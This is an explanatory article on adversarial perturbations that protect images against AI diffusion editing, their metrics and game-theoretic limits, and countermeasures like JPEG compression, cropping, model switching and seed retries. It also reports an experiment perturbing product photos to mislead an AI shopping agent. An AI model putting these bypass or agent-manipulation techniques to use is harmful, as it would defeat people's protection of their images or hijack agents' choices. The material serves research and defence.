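# Adversarial image protections against diffusion editing, and the randomisation, model switching and image transforms used to defeat them

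## How a small change to an image is meant to stop an AI from editing it

A protective perturbation is a small, computed change that someone makes to an image's pixels before publishing it, so that AI editing fails. People should notice little or no difference, but an editing model (a diffusion or flow model that edits images from written instructions) should return something useless, such as a distorted scene or a convincing picture of somebody else. Two research groups proposed such protections for diffusion models in February 2023, and newer versions have followed as editing models changed.

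The idea comes from security research on "adversarial examples", images with changes too faint for people to see that can make a neural network classify them wrongly. Researchers have studied these for over a decade, mostly as a weakness to repair. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey work that uses this weakness to benefit image owners. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, hope only to make quick, unskilled AI editing harder. They concede that anyone with the skill can still fake a picture in Photoshop.

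### How a diffusion model edits an image

The early protections target latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, and Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, made it widely available. These models work on a compressed version of the image. An encoder, E, turns the pixels into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. With a compression factor of 8, one of several that Rombach and colleagues tried, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with a few numbers at each position. At the end, a decoder turns a latent back into pixels.

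The generating happens in between. During training, the developers mix random noise into the latents of a great many images, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

L = average of ‖n − n_θ(z_t, t)‖²

Here n is the noise, z_t is the latent after noising to level t, and n_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. Because the network can predict noise, the model can also remove it, starting from a latent of pure noise, subtracting part of the predicted noise and repeating (Salman and colleagues used 100 steps). The instruction enters at every step through cross-attention, which weights the words of the text differently for each position in the grid.

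An edit also has to resemble its source. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding noise to the source image and then denoising the result. Adding more noise lets the model change the image more, but the output resembles the source less. Some editing tools also take a mask that marks the region to repaint. In one of Salman and colleagues' examples, the mask excludes the heads of two men at a tennis match, and the model turns everything around them into a wedding.

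Edits vary because the software uses noise drawn from a random-number generator. A number called the seed fixes the draw. With the same image, instruction and settings, the same seed gives the same edit and a new seed gives a different one. Some sampling methods draw more noise at each denoising step. Salman and colleagues first searched for a seed that produced a realistic edit of the unprotected image, then used that seed on the protected one. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it does not show whether another seed would have produced a realistic edit of the protected image.

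### The protector's calculation

The person who adds the perturbation, the protector, needs a model to compute it against. This surrogate model may or may not be the one that somebody later uses for the edit. Call the image x and the perturbation δ. The task is then to

maximise L(x + δ), with every pixel value changed by at most ε

where L is some loss, a number that grows as the edit goes wrong, and ε is the perturbation budget. Papers usually write the constraint as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

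No formula gives the best δ directly, so protectors search for it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as a series of small steps in place of a single large one. The computer works out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves each value by a small fixed amount in that direction, cuts back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and starts again:

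δ ← Proj_ε( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)) )

Here α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient, and Proj_ε cuts the change back to within the budget ε. To minimise a distance, the protector replaces the plus with a minus. Salman and colleagues took 200 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 16/255. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so in practice the surrogate has to be an open model that the protector can run.

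Image files commonly store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and the budget ε limits how far each number can move. With ε = 4, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the range. With ε = 8 the limits are 112 and 128 (3.1%), and with ε = 16 they are 104 and 136 (6.3%). Each shift is slight, but a 512 by 512 image holds 786,432 such values, and the search sets each one separately. The pattern of the shifts matters much more than their size. When Salman and colleagues added random noise of the same strength, it did little to disrupt the edits.

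### Aiming at the encoder

PhotoGuard, the method of Salman and colleagues, comes in two forms. The cheaper is their encoder attack, which looks for the δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖²

where z_target is the latent of some uninformative picture, for instance a plain grey one. People still see two men watching tennis. The encoder, however, now produces something close to the latent of a grey rectangle, and the rest of the edit starts from there.

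The perturbation gets through the encoder even though the encoder is meant to discard detail that people cannot see. The search for the perturbation runs through the encoder itself, so it settles on faint patterns that the encoder responds to.

The text instruction still affects the edited image. In Salman and colleagues' example, the prompt "two men in a wedding" produced two men in wedding suits, though the image had visible flaws.

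### Aiming at the denoising

PhotoGuard's other form, the diffusion attack, targets the whole editing process, from input image to output image. If f is the complete editing model, the protector chooses the change δ to minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖², so that the final output approaches a grey image or random noise. In the tennis example, the wedding suits disappeared. The attack needs a lot of memory, because computing the gradient means tracing every denoising step backwards. This exceeded the 40 GB on a graphics processor, so Salman and colleagues traced only a few of the steps.

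*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), published at about the same time, presents AdvDM, which avoids the long chain. AdvDM reuses the training loss given above, but it adjusts the image to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the network to reduce it. Because the loss is an average over noise levels and noise draws, each of AdvDM's 40 steps samples a new noise level and new noise, then follows the gradient for that sample alone. The default budget is 8/255.

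Liang and colleagues describe the result as an image that the model gives a low probability of being real. This is a reasonable intuition but not a proof, because the training loss is only an upper limit on the negative logarithm of the probability, and that limit can be large even when the probability is ordinary. The evidence for the method is experimental. In a test on photographs of aeroplanes, precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that still resembled the originals, fell from 66% without protection to 9% at ε = 4 and 4% at ε = 8. Doubling ε again, to 16, lowered it only slightly further, to 1.5%.

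Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, put the two aims together. Mist maximises

w · L(x + δ) − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖

where L is the denoising loss, y is a target picture and w sets the balance between them. The choice of target turned out to matter a good deal. A black image worked worst, and high-contrast pictures gave stronger protection. Liang and Wu suspect that the two aims partly interfere with each other, since changing w did not shift the results in any consistent way.

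*DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a later refinement for editors that take a mask. The team noticed that these models produce fine facial detail at the first denoising step, where ordinary diffusion models produce only rough outlines. Their perturbation therefore targets that step alone, so each update takes only one pass through the network. They also vary the mask's shape during the search, because the protector cannot know what outline the person editing the image will draw.

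### Aiming at attention

Newer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) handle the source image differently. FLUX.1 Kontext is a transformer, a network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens (short lists of numbers, each representing a patch of the image or a piece of text). An encoder turns the source image into tokens, and the model appends these to the tokens of the image it is generating. The output starts as pure noise and changes step by step, and at each step the model receives the source tokens again, with no noise added. The model is trained with flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network predicts the direction between noise and image.

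Information passes from the source image to the output through attention. For each output token, the model gives every token in the sequence a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' contents. If an output token will become part of an eye, most of the weight can go to the source tokens that show the eye.

In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) tried the older method on Kontext, using projected gradient descent to raise the model's own training loss, much as AdvDM does for diffusion models. The edits had mild blur and odd lighting, but the face was still plainly recognisable. Edits of unprotected photos scored 0.78 for facial similarity to the source, and edits of photos protected this way scored 0.60. The researchers then deleted the model's attention weights that run from the output to the source, and the resulting picture depended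 only on the text.

DeContext searches for a change to the source image that has the same effect, by minimising the average share of attention that output tokens place on source tokens. The protector doesn't know which instruction or seed will be used, so each of the 800 search steps draws one of 60 stock instructions and new noise. Each step also draws a noise level from the earliest part of the process, where the source has most influence, and the search concentrates on the layers where the share of attention on the source is highest. Facial similarity in the same test fell to 0.16.

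VETO, the method of Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, works on the same link with a nearly opposite aim. It maximises the entropy of the attention between source and output, in both directions:

H = −Σ A_ij log A_ij

where A_ij is the weight that token i places on token j. Suppose an output token places 0.4 of its attention on the source. If all of that falls on a single source token, it contributes 0.37 to the sum. If it spreads evenly over 1,000 source tokens, it contributes 3.13. In the spread-out case the output token receives an average of the whole picture, and an average contains no particular eye. DeContext would push the 0.4 towards zero. Grebe and colleagues object that whatever attention survives such suppression can remain concentrated on the most informative tokens.

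VETO also avoids stock instructions by using an empty instruction in its search. It replaces the half-finished output with a noised copy of the protected image. Because that copy depends on the protected pixels, the gradient can reach them through it.

Shen and colleagues call the older protections "useless" on transformer editors, which goes further than their evidence. They showed that raising the training loss fails on Kontext, but in their comparison they ran AdvDM and similar methods on the older models those methods were designed for. When Grebe and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard's encoder attack against the encoder of FLUX.2, Kontext's successor, it still stopped most edits, though it needed a perturbation budget of 12 or 16 where VETO needed 4. The encoder therefore remained a workable target, and the main benefit of targeting attention instead is a fainter perturbation. Grebe and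 colleagues judged PhotoGuard's diffusion attack impractical on FLUX.2 because it requires tracing gradients back through the generation process of a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Two parties with interchangeable names

An unauthorised editor is someone who wants to edit the published image without consent. The protector acts first and cannot revise copies already in circulation, so the unauthorised editor has the advantage of acting last. Anything the editor does to weaken the protection is a countermeasure.

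The research papers have no agreed names for these roles, and some assign "attacker" and "defender" in opposite ways:

- For Grebe and colleagues the attacker is the person editing the image. Choi and colleagues likewise set a "malicious user" against a "defender" who adds the perturbation.
- Salman and colleagues call the person editing the "adversary", yet their own protections are the "encoder attack" and the "diffusion attack".
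- Shen and colleagues have "defense" in their title and "attack" through most of their method section, for the same perturbation.
- For Liang and colleagues the perturbation is the attack, so JPEG compression, which weakens it, appears in their tables as a "defense".

"The defence failed" can mean either that the protection broke or that it held. Zhang and colleagues use the terms "protector" and "adversary", and note that this reverses the classical usage.

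### Editing an image and learning from it

Papers on protection deal with two kinds of misuse. In direct editing, someone gives a model one picture and an instruction, and the model itself doesn't change. In the other kind, someone teaches the model a person's face or an artist's style from a handful of pictures. Textual inversion does this by learning a new "word" that stands for what the pictures have in common, and DreamBooth does it by fine-tuning the network, which means training it further. The user can then generate new pictures without supplying the originals again.

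A perturbation can stop one use of a diffusion model but not another. Liang and Wu report that PhotoGuard works against image-to-image editing but fails against textual inversion. Of the two parts of Mist, the denoising loss gave stronger protection against textual inversion, which leaves the denoising network unchanged, while the encoder target did somewhat better against DreamBooth. Liang and Wu plausibly suggest that this is because DreamBooth retrains the denoising network, making a perturbation fitted to the old network less effective, but normally leaves the encoder alone.

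Authors often cite results on learning as if they described editing. AdvDM's numbers, including the aeroplane figures above, come from textual inversion on groups of five images, and its evidence on direct editing consists of example pictures. Glaze, a tool that artists use against style imitation, and Anti-DreamBooth are also designed to disrupt learning. Editors like Kontext need one photograph and no fine-tuning, so there is no training for a protection to disrupt.

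### How researchers measure success

Edit success rate (ESR) is the most direct measure. It is the share of attempted edits that a judge rates as following the instruction while keeping the source content. Grebe and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and compared its ratings with human ones. An edit fails if it does not meet the request, changes the face into someone else's, or has flaws that make the picture unusable. Some edits fail even when the image is unprotected. On Grebe and colleagues' own set of 300 tasks, FLUX.2 succeeded on 81% of unprotected images and FIBO-Edit, another open editor, on 58%.

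Cropping or compressing an image can spoil an edit all by itself, and relative ESR corrects for this:

relative ESR = (ESR of protected images after a treatment) ÷ (ESR of unprotected images after the same treatment)

At 0, no edit gets through. At 1, the perturbation makes no difference, and chance can carry the figure slightly higher.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel. It equals 10 · log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared difference), in decibels, and a higher figure means closer images. If every pixel value changes by the full budget ε, PSNR is about 36 decibels at ε = 4, 30 at ε = 8 and 24 at ε = 16, the lowest possible value for each budget. VETO's protected images at ε = 4 score just under 37, so their perturbations use nearly all of the budget.

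LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network. It tends to match human impressions better than raw pixel differences do. Identical images score 0. VETO's protected images score 0.054 at ε = 4, 0.167 at ε = 8 and 0.382 at ε = 16, so the measured damage grows about sevenfold as the budget ε grows fourfold.

Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ. A network reduces each image to a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of those features between the two sets. A lower FID means the sets are more similar.

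For PSNR and FID, the direction that favours the protector depends on which images go into the comparison:

| Measure | What it compares | Favours the protector | Used this way by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | Each edit with its source and instruction | Low | Grebe and colleagues |
| Relative ESR | Success rates of protected and unprotected images | Low | Grebe and colleagues |
| PSNR | Protected image and original | High | Grebe and colleagues |
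| PSNR | Edit of the protected image and edit of the original | Low | Salman and colleagues; Choi and colleagues |
| LPIPS | Protected image and original | Low | Grebe and colleagues |
| FID | Edits of protected images and edits of originals | High | Salman and colleagues |
| FID | Generated images and source images | High | Liang and colleagues; Liang and Wu |
| FID | Edited faces and clean real faces | Low | Shen and colleagues |

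The last two rows conflict because the two groups want the AI's output to fail in different ways. Liang and colleagues count a ruined picture as a success, but Shen and colleagues want a realistic picture of the wrong person, so a high FID is a bad result for their method.

FID values from different papers can't be compared directly. AdvDM raised FID from 54 to 186 in the aeroplane test, which was a strong result, but edits of unprotected faces scored 200 in one of Shen and colleagues' tests. FID can also stay almost the same when another measure changes substantially. At ε = 2, AdvDM raised FID only from 54.0 to 54.5, while precision fell from 66% to 30%.

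## Theory: what is gained by choosing the countermeasure last

Anyone who downloads a protected image can choose how to transform it, which editing model to use and which seed to draw, then look at the result and choose again. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the protector commits to one perturbation before release and afterwards can neither see nor restrict what happens to the image. The person editing it doesn't need to know how the protection works.

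This is a two-player game. Let q(δ; t, f) be the probability that an edit fails when the unauthorised editor applies an input transform t, such as compression or cropping, and then edits with model f, using a random seed. The protector moves first and chooses the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, to make q high. The unauthorised editor then chooses t and f to make q low. Trying new seeds doesn't change q, but it gives the editor more attempts.

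### One pipeline, an average or the worst case

Suppose the protector knows exactly which transform t₀ and model f₀ the image will meet. The task is then to

maximise q(δ; t₀, f₀)

PhotoGuard's diffusion attack comes close to this, since it computes the perturbation against one model and assumes no transform. A protector who knows only how often each combination occurs, as a distribution D, can instead

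maximise E_(t,f)∼D [ q(δ; t, f) ]

where E means the average. A more cautious protector lists the combinations that somebody might use, as a menu M, and tries to

maximise min_(t,f)∈M q(δ; t, f)

A protection's worst-case success rate can't exceed its average and can be far lower. A perturbation that blocks every edit after nine of ten equally common transforms, but none after the tenth, scores 90% on average and 0% in the worst case. An unauthorised editor can find the transform that defeats the protection by trying all ten and looking at the pictures. Giving the editor another option can lower the worst case but can't raise it, so a new editing model released after the image was published never helps the protector.

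The usual way to pursue the average is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and three co-authors introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), where they wanted a single example to fool a classifier under a whole distribution of transformations. They treated the rendering of a 3D object as one such transformation, and made physical objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints. For image protection, q itself is awkward to optimise, since a finished edit simply fails or doesn't. Protectors replace it with a loss L that has a gradient:

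maximise E_t∼T [ L(f(t(x + δ))) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

T is a distribution of transforms, such as rotations by a random angle. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the computer draws m transforms and follows

(1/m) · Σ ∇L(f(t_j(x + δ)))

The rest of projected gradient descent stays the same, but each step takes about m times as much computation. AdvDM applies the same idea to random noise levels instead of transforms, DiffusionGuard to varied masks, and DeContext to random instructions.

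On classifiers, using a few samples helps a lot, and the benefit of adding more depends on the perturbation budget ε. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that using five samples instead of one made perturbations substantially more effective against JPEG compression and against a diffusion model that rebuilds the image, while using ten added little and took much longer. In *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 cut a randomised classifier's accuracy by a further 6 points at ε = 1 and by about 19 points at ε = 4 and ε = 8.

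A good average direction can still fit poorly with any particular draw of noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines classifiers that first rebuild the image with a diffusion model, using fresh noise each time. The correlation between the EOT gradient and the ideal gradient for the noise actually drawn averaged only 0.17. The paper therefore treats EOT as a kind of transfer, in which a perturbation computed on some draws has to work on others.

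### A toy game with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that an unauthorised editor can use either of two models and the protector can choose between two perturbations. Perturbation A makes 95% of edits fail on model 1 and 20% on model 2. A joint perturbation, computed against both models, makes 70% fail on each. Perturbation A is the better choice only if the editor uses model 1.

| What the unauthorised editor does | Success against A | Success against the joint perturbation |
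|---|---|---|
| Always uses model 1 | 5% | 30% |
| Picks a model at random | 42.5% | 30% |
| Picks the more favourable model, knowing the perturbation | 80% | 30% |
| Tries each model once | 81% | 51% |

If people use model 1 for more than two thirds of all edits, A blocks more edits on average. The joint perturbation has the better worst case whichever models people use, because there is no model against which it is weak.

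The bottom row assumes that the two tries are independent, so both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 against A and 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 against the joint perturbation. Real failures may be correlated, because some images are harder to edit than others. If the images edited successfully on the two models overlap as much as possible, the attacker's success rate falls to 80% against A and 30% against the joint perturbation. If they overlap as little as possible, it rises to 85% and 60%. The joint perturbation protects better in every case, but the attacker's success rate against it can be up to 21 points lower than the independence assumption implies.

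The protector also loses by moving first in this example. Suppose a second perturbation, B, reverses A's results, blocking 95% of edits on model 2 and 20% on model 1. A protector who knew which model the unauthorised editor had chosen could use A or B accordingly and block 95% of edits, but one who must commit in advance can guarantee only 70%, by using the joint perturbation. Tossing a coin between A and B doesn't help, since it blocks an average of 57.5% on either model and the editor can try both models anyway.

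Model rotation, which means switching among editing models so that the protector can't target a single one, helps an editor whose habits the protector can predict. Against an editor known to use only model 1, the protector would choose A and the editor would succeed 5% of the time, while against one known to alternate at random, the protector would choose the joint perturbation and the editor would succeed 30% of the time. But if the image is already protected with A, choosing a model at random succeeds 42.5% of the time, and choosing the better one after comparing results succeeds 80% of the time. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing after publication, and randomness is a weaker substitute for editors who can't compare results.

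### Trying again with a new seed

Retrying requires neither another model nor a transform. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of retries on classifiers that add random noise to their input in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If such a classifier labels a perturbed image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. An attacker who needs only one mistake can therefore keep resubmitting the same image. The researchers classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and used the results to calculate the effect of repeated attempts. At every setting they tried, the randomised classifier did worse with enough attempts than a version that reused the same noise every time.

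In their experiment, the person who made the perturbation does the retrying, but in image editing the unauthorised editor does. Randomness in the editing model therefore disadvantages the protector, because the editor needs only one usable picture and can discard the rest.

How quickly protection weakens over repeated attempts depends on how its failures are distributed across images. Suppose it blocks 70% of single attempts. If every image has the same 70% chance of being protected on each attempt, only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of images will still be unedited after five attempts. If instead the protection always works on 70% of images and never works on the other 30%, then 70% will remain unedited however many attempts are made. Both cases give the same success rate with one attempt per image, so distinguishing them requires repeated attempts.

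### What classifier researchers learned about random defences

In research on image classifiers, the person who adds the perturbation is the attacker, and transforms, random noise and changes of model are defences. For several years, random defences looked strong. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The strongest attack they tried reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They considered an attack over a larger set of random choices computationally impossible.

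Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran such an attack using EOT, and accuracy fell to 0% within a budget of about 8/255. They counted an image as fooled only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. Their explanation is that many defences had merely hidden the gradient that an attack follows, leaving the underlying weakness in place. They called this "obfuscated gradients" and found it in three forms:

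- Shattered gradients arise when an operation has no useful slope, as with the rounding in JPEG compression.
- Stochastic gradients change from one random draw to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation.

Each form of obfuscated gradient has a workaround. EOT deals with randomness. For JPEG, the computer runs the real compression forwards but computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. This approximation is slightly wrong at each step but works well enough over many steps. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. This is encouraging for protectors, because a perturbation may still survive a transform that looks impossible to compute gradients through, provided the protector anticipated that transform.

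Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether EOT was necessary. They attacked five published random defences again using ordinary projected gradient descent, with one random draw per step, and succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Because each step uses a new draw, many small steps already do some of the averaging that EOT does. EOT helped when the randomness was strong. Against heavy random noise, it raised the success rate from 34.8% to 40.3%, with 1,000 gradient computations in both cases.

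Gao and colleagues also identified a trade-off, which they proved in a simplified setting and observed in experiments. A classifier that gives the same answer whatever the random transform gains no protection from it. If the transform does affect its answers, the classifier becomes less reliable on ordinary images, so developers train it to cope, which reduces the protection. A similar condition plausibly applies to an unauthorised editor, whose transform has to change how the model responds to the perturbation without changing how it responds to the picture.

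But some random defences can help. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that random transforms gave no robustness on one set of photographs but substantial robustness on another set of much smaller images. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) makes a theoretical case for randomising by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game. Assuming a small penalty for perturbing an image needlessly, it shows that no fixed classifier and fixed attack can be best responses to each other, and that a random mixture of two classifiers has a better worst case than the single classifier it starts from. An attack that works well on one classifier in the pair tends to fail on the other, so it succeeds only part of the time. In the paper's main experiment, the mixture kept 55%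 accuracy under attack, against 42% for one classifier trained to resist attacks.

The apparent conflict with Lucas and colleagues, who advise against randomness, comes from different assumptions about retries. Pinot and colleagues give the attacker one attempt, while Lucas and colleagues let the attacker resubmit until the weaker classifier comes up. A protector gets one attempt per published image, so Pinot and colleagues' assumption, which favours mixing, is the one that fits image editing.

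In any game of this kind, the perturbation maker does at least as well by responding to a known classifier as by committing first. Pinot and colleagues show that in their game committing first is strictly worse, and conclude that a perturbation meant for every classifier will be less effective than one tailored to a given classifier. Someone who protects an image and publishes it has committed first and is in this weaker position, although the proof covers binary classification, not image editing.

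### When the perturbation maker doesn't know what is coming

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perturbation's maker gains by knowing the countermeasure in advance. They tested an AI shopping agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products, with one product photo perturbed to make it pick the wrong one. When the maker didn't know that the page would go through JPEG compression, the agent still chose correctly on 40.0% of pages. When the maker knew and included the compression in the calculation, this fell to 8.3%. With a sample of only 60 pages, the second figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%, but the drop is clear.

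Attackers gained less from knowing the defence when it was a diffusion model that rebuilt the page. This knowledge reduced accuracy from 87.5% to 57.5%, but only from 89.2% to 80.8% when the rebuilding used more noise in most of the page. Lin and colleagues treat the lower figures as upper bounds on accuracy, because a better attack might reduce them further. Their perturbation budget was 64/255, which is clearly visible and far above what protectors use, so the effects may differ in size with faint perturbations.

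The same researchers also varied the range of compression that perturbations were computed to survive, this time with a budget of 8/255 and an agent answering questions about photographs. After strong compression, the agent's accuracy was 70.6% against perturbations computed to survive only milder compression. When the perturbations also included one computed over a wider range that covered strong compression, accuracy fell to 58.5%. EOT optimises a perturbation for a distribution of transformations fixed in advance, so an opponent who chooses later can pick a transformation outside it.

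This limits what a protector can learn from the classifier results. Athalye and colleagues attacked defences that other researchers had already published in full, so their results show that a perturbation can beat a known set of random transforms, but not that it can beat a set chosen later. Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing hinders an attacker who knows little about the transforms and can make few test queries, and a protector can't query an editing model that doesn't exist yet. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues similarly judge that, because protectors can't recompute the signal after release, success against people who don't know about the protection is weak evidence of success against people who do.

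The unauthorised editor can also combine options. Zhao and colleagues point out that a perturbation's failure to transfer has worse consequences with image models than with classifiers, because an image model that the perturbation doesn't affect may redraw the picture without it. The editor can then edit the clean copy with the model the protector had targeted. In the toy game, the editor could use model 2 to undo A and then edit with model 1, where A was supposed to block 95% of edits.

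This affects how protections should be scored. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack for each image and then averaging over images. Averaging each attack over all images first, and then picking the best attack, understates the danger. An image should therefore count as safe only if every countermeasure considered fails on it. If three transforms each recovered a different 30% of images, the best single transform would recover only 30%, but all three together would recover 90%.

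### The same argument about face recognition

Researchers had this dispute over protections against face recognition before diffusion editing became common. Fawkes and LowKey let people perturb their photos before posting them. A face recognition model trained on those photos learns misleading features, and should fail to recognise the same person in an ordinary picture. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that this can't work for long. Users perturb each picture once, but a company can keep it and choose a training method later, and old pictures stay useful because a face changes little in ten years.

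The researchers tested two ways of exploiting the delay. In one, the company runs the public tool on other people's photos and trains its model to ignore the changes. Before this training, the model misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, it misidentified protected users no more often than anyone else. In the other, the company knows nothing about the tools and waits for a newer recognition model. The April 2021 update of Fawkes, a tool first released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, an image model released in the same month as LowKey.

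The Fawkes developers responded by updating the tool. Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on the recognition model it targeted, but it couldn't change photos already online. When half of a user's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate on the same model was 6%. This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the comparison with an arms race, in which each side can respond to the other's latest move.

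The researchers also consider whether secret randomness for each user might stop a company from learning the perturbation from other people's photos. Nobody had built such a tool, and it wouldn't help against a company that waits for a better recogniser. A more robust recogniser might be less accurate on ordinary photos, but running it alongside an accurate one removed that loss of accuracy in their tests. They acknowledge that they used pre-aligned photographs with one protected user at a time. Those conditions could affect how quickly a protection fails, but the company would still choose its countermeasure after the photos were protected.

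A more serious objection is that the protector sometimes moves last. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the advantage flips when someone perturbs an image to fool a model already in use, because the model's owner has then committed first. Protection against editing resembles this case in that the perturbed image goes straight into a finished model. If everybody used one editing service that never changed, a protector with access to its model could tailor the perturbation to it and would move last. The unauthorised editor regains the advantage as soon as the service updates its model or the editor switches to another, which is easier than retraining a face recognition system.

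Their evidence is also consistent with protections that last a while. LowKey still worked against MagFace, which came out two months after it, so a newer model doesn't always defeat an older perturbation. Their claim that protection will inevitably decline is a well-supported forecast based on a few years of models. A delay of months could be worth having for a photo that somebody wants to misuse this week, and Salman and colleagues only hoped to make quick edits harder. The same delay is worth much less for a portrait that will stay online for decades, and it may even do harm if people post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

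A face recognition system can identify a person from a single unprotected photo, even if all their other photos are perturbed. In diffusion editing, an unprotected photo doesn't make the protected ones any easier to edit, but someone who only wants a fake picture of that person can start from the unprotected photo instead.

### How much disruption fits within the budget

The order of moves shows who has the advantage but not how large it is. At ε = 0 the protector cannot change the image, so the protection blocks no edits. At ε = 255 the protector can replace the image with a grey rectangle, which nobody can edit into a convincing version of the original but which is also useless to viewers. Useful protections lie near the bottom of this range, and the game gives no formula for how many edits they can block.

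How much an unauthorised editor gains by choosing last depends largely on whether editing models share their weaknesses. If they do, one faint perturbation might block 90% of edits on both models in the toy game, and somebody who tried each once would succeed only 19% of the time, assuming independent tries. If the weaknesses are separate, using the same small pixel changes against both models makes them less effective against each. The joint perturbation might then block only 40% of edits on each, and the same two tries would succeed 84% of the time. Pinot and colleagues' result implies some loss from targeting every model at once, but it is compatible with either outcome. Similarly, the protector's prospects against transforms depend on how much of the picture the editor must sacrifice to remove the perturbation.

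## Experiments with ordinary image transforms and repeated attempts

Saving a protected picture as a JPEG file was one of the first countermeasures researchers tried, and it worked. Two months after PhotoGuard appeared, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023), in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, compressed PhotoGuard-protected images and then edited them with the Stable Diffusion model that PhotoGuard had targeted. In one example, they used a prompt to add heavy rain and mud to a photograph of a dog on grass. The edit of the protected photo did not preserve the original dog, and a front paw merged into something like foam. The edit of the compressed copy kept the dog and showed more prominent rain than an edit of the unprotected photo.

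Compression worked against both forms of PhotoGuard, though in these examples the diffusion attack withstood slightly more compression than the encoder attack. The evidence is a set of sample pictures without success rates, so it shows that compression can defeat PhotoGuard but not how often. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add that this can happen by accident, for instance when a device saves screenshots as JPEG files by default.

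They conclude that no faint perturbation yet gives adequate protection where misuse would be serious. They argue in part that because people can still recognise a protected picture, some function must be able to recover its content. That is true, but such a function may still be hard to build into an editing model.

The idea of using JPEG this way came from work on classifiers. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed compressing images before classifying them, because adversarial changes tend to be in detail that people don't notice, which JPEG discards. It also warned that heavy compression alone may confuse the classifier.

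### What compression and resampling do to the pattern

JPEG software cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern. The software divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Finer patterns usually have larger steps, because people notice errors in them less.

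If the rounding step is 20 and the perturbation adds 6 to a coefficient, rounding can either erase the change or enlarge it. A coefficient of 1 becomes 7, and both values round to 0, so the change disappears. A coefficient of 47 becomes 53, and these values round to 40 and 60, so the change grows from 6 to 20. Smooth areas of a photograph have many coefficients near zero, so compression removes much of the perturbation there. In textured areas, compression distorts the perturbation instead, which can weaken the protection just as much because the effect on the model depends on the exact pattern of changes.

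The budget ε limits how well a perturbation can resist compression. If every pixel in a greyscale block changes by the full ε, the root-mean-square change across the block's 64 coefficients is also ε. At ε = 4, a perturbation that uses all the patterns equally therefore changes each coefficient by 4, well under half a step of 20. One concentrated in a single pattern can change that pattern's coefficient by up to 32 (4 × √64). Protectors can thus make perturbations that survive compression, but only from fewer and coarser patterns, which people see more easily.

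Cropping, resizing and rotation damage a perturbation by moving it. An encoder with a compression factor of 8 reduces each patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels to one position in the latent, and the protector optimises every pixel change for its place on that grid. Cropping an image and enlarging it again, or rotating it by a few degrees, moves most pixels to different places on the grid.

The software also has to calculate new pixel values by averaging neighbours. If the perturbation raised one pixel by 4 and lowered the next by 4, the two changes cancel in a new pixel halfway between them. Averaging changes the photograph itself much less, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Blurring averages neighbours in the same way but doesn't move anything in the image.

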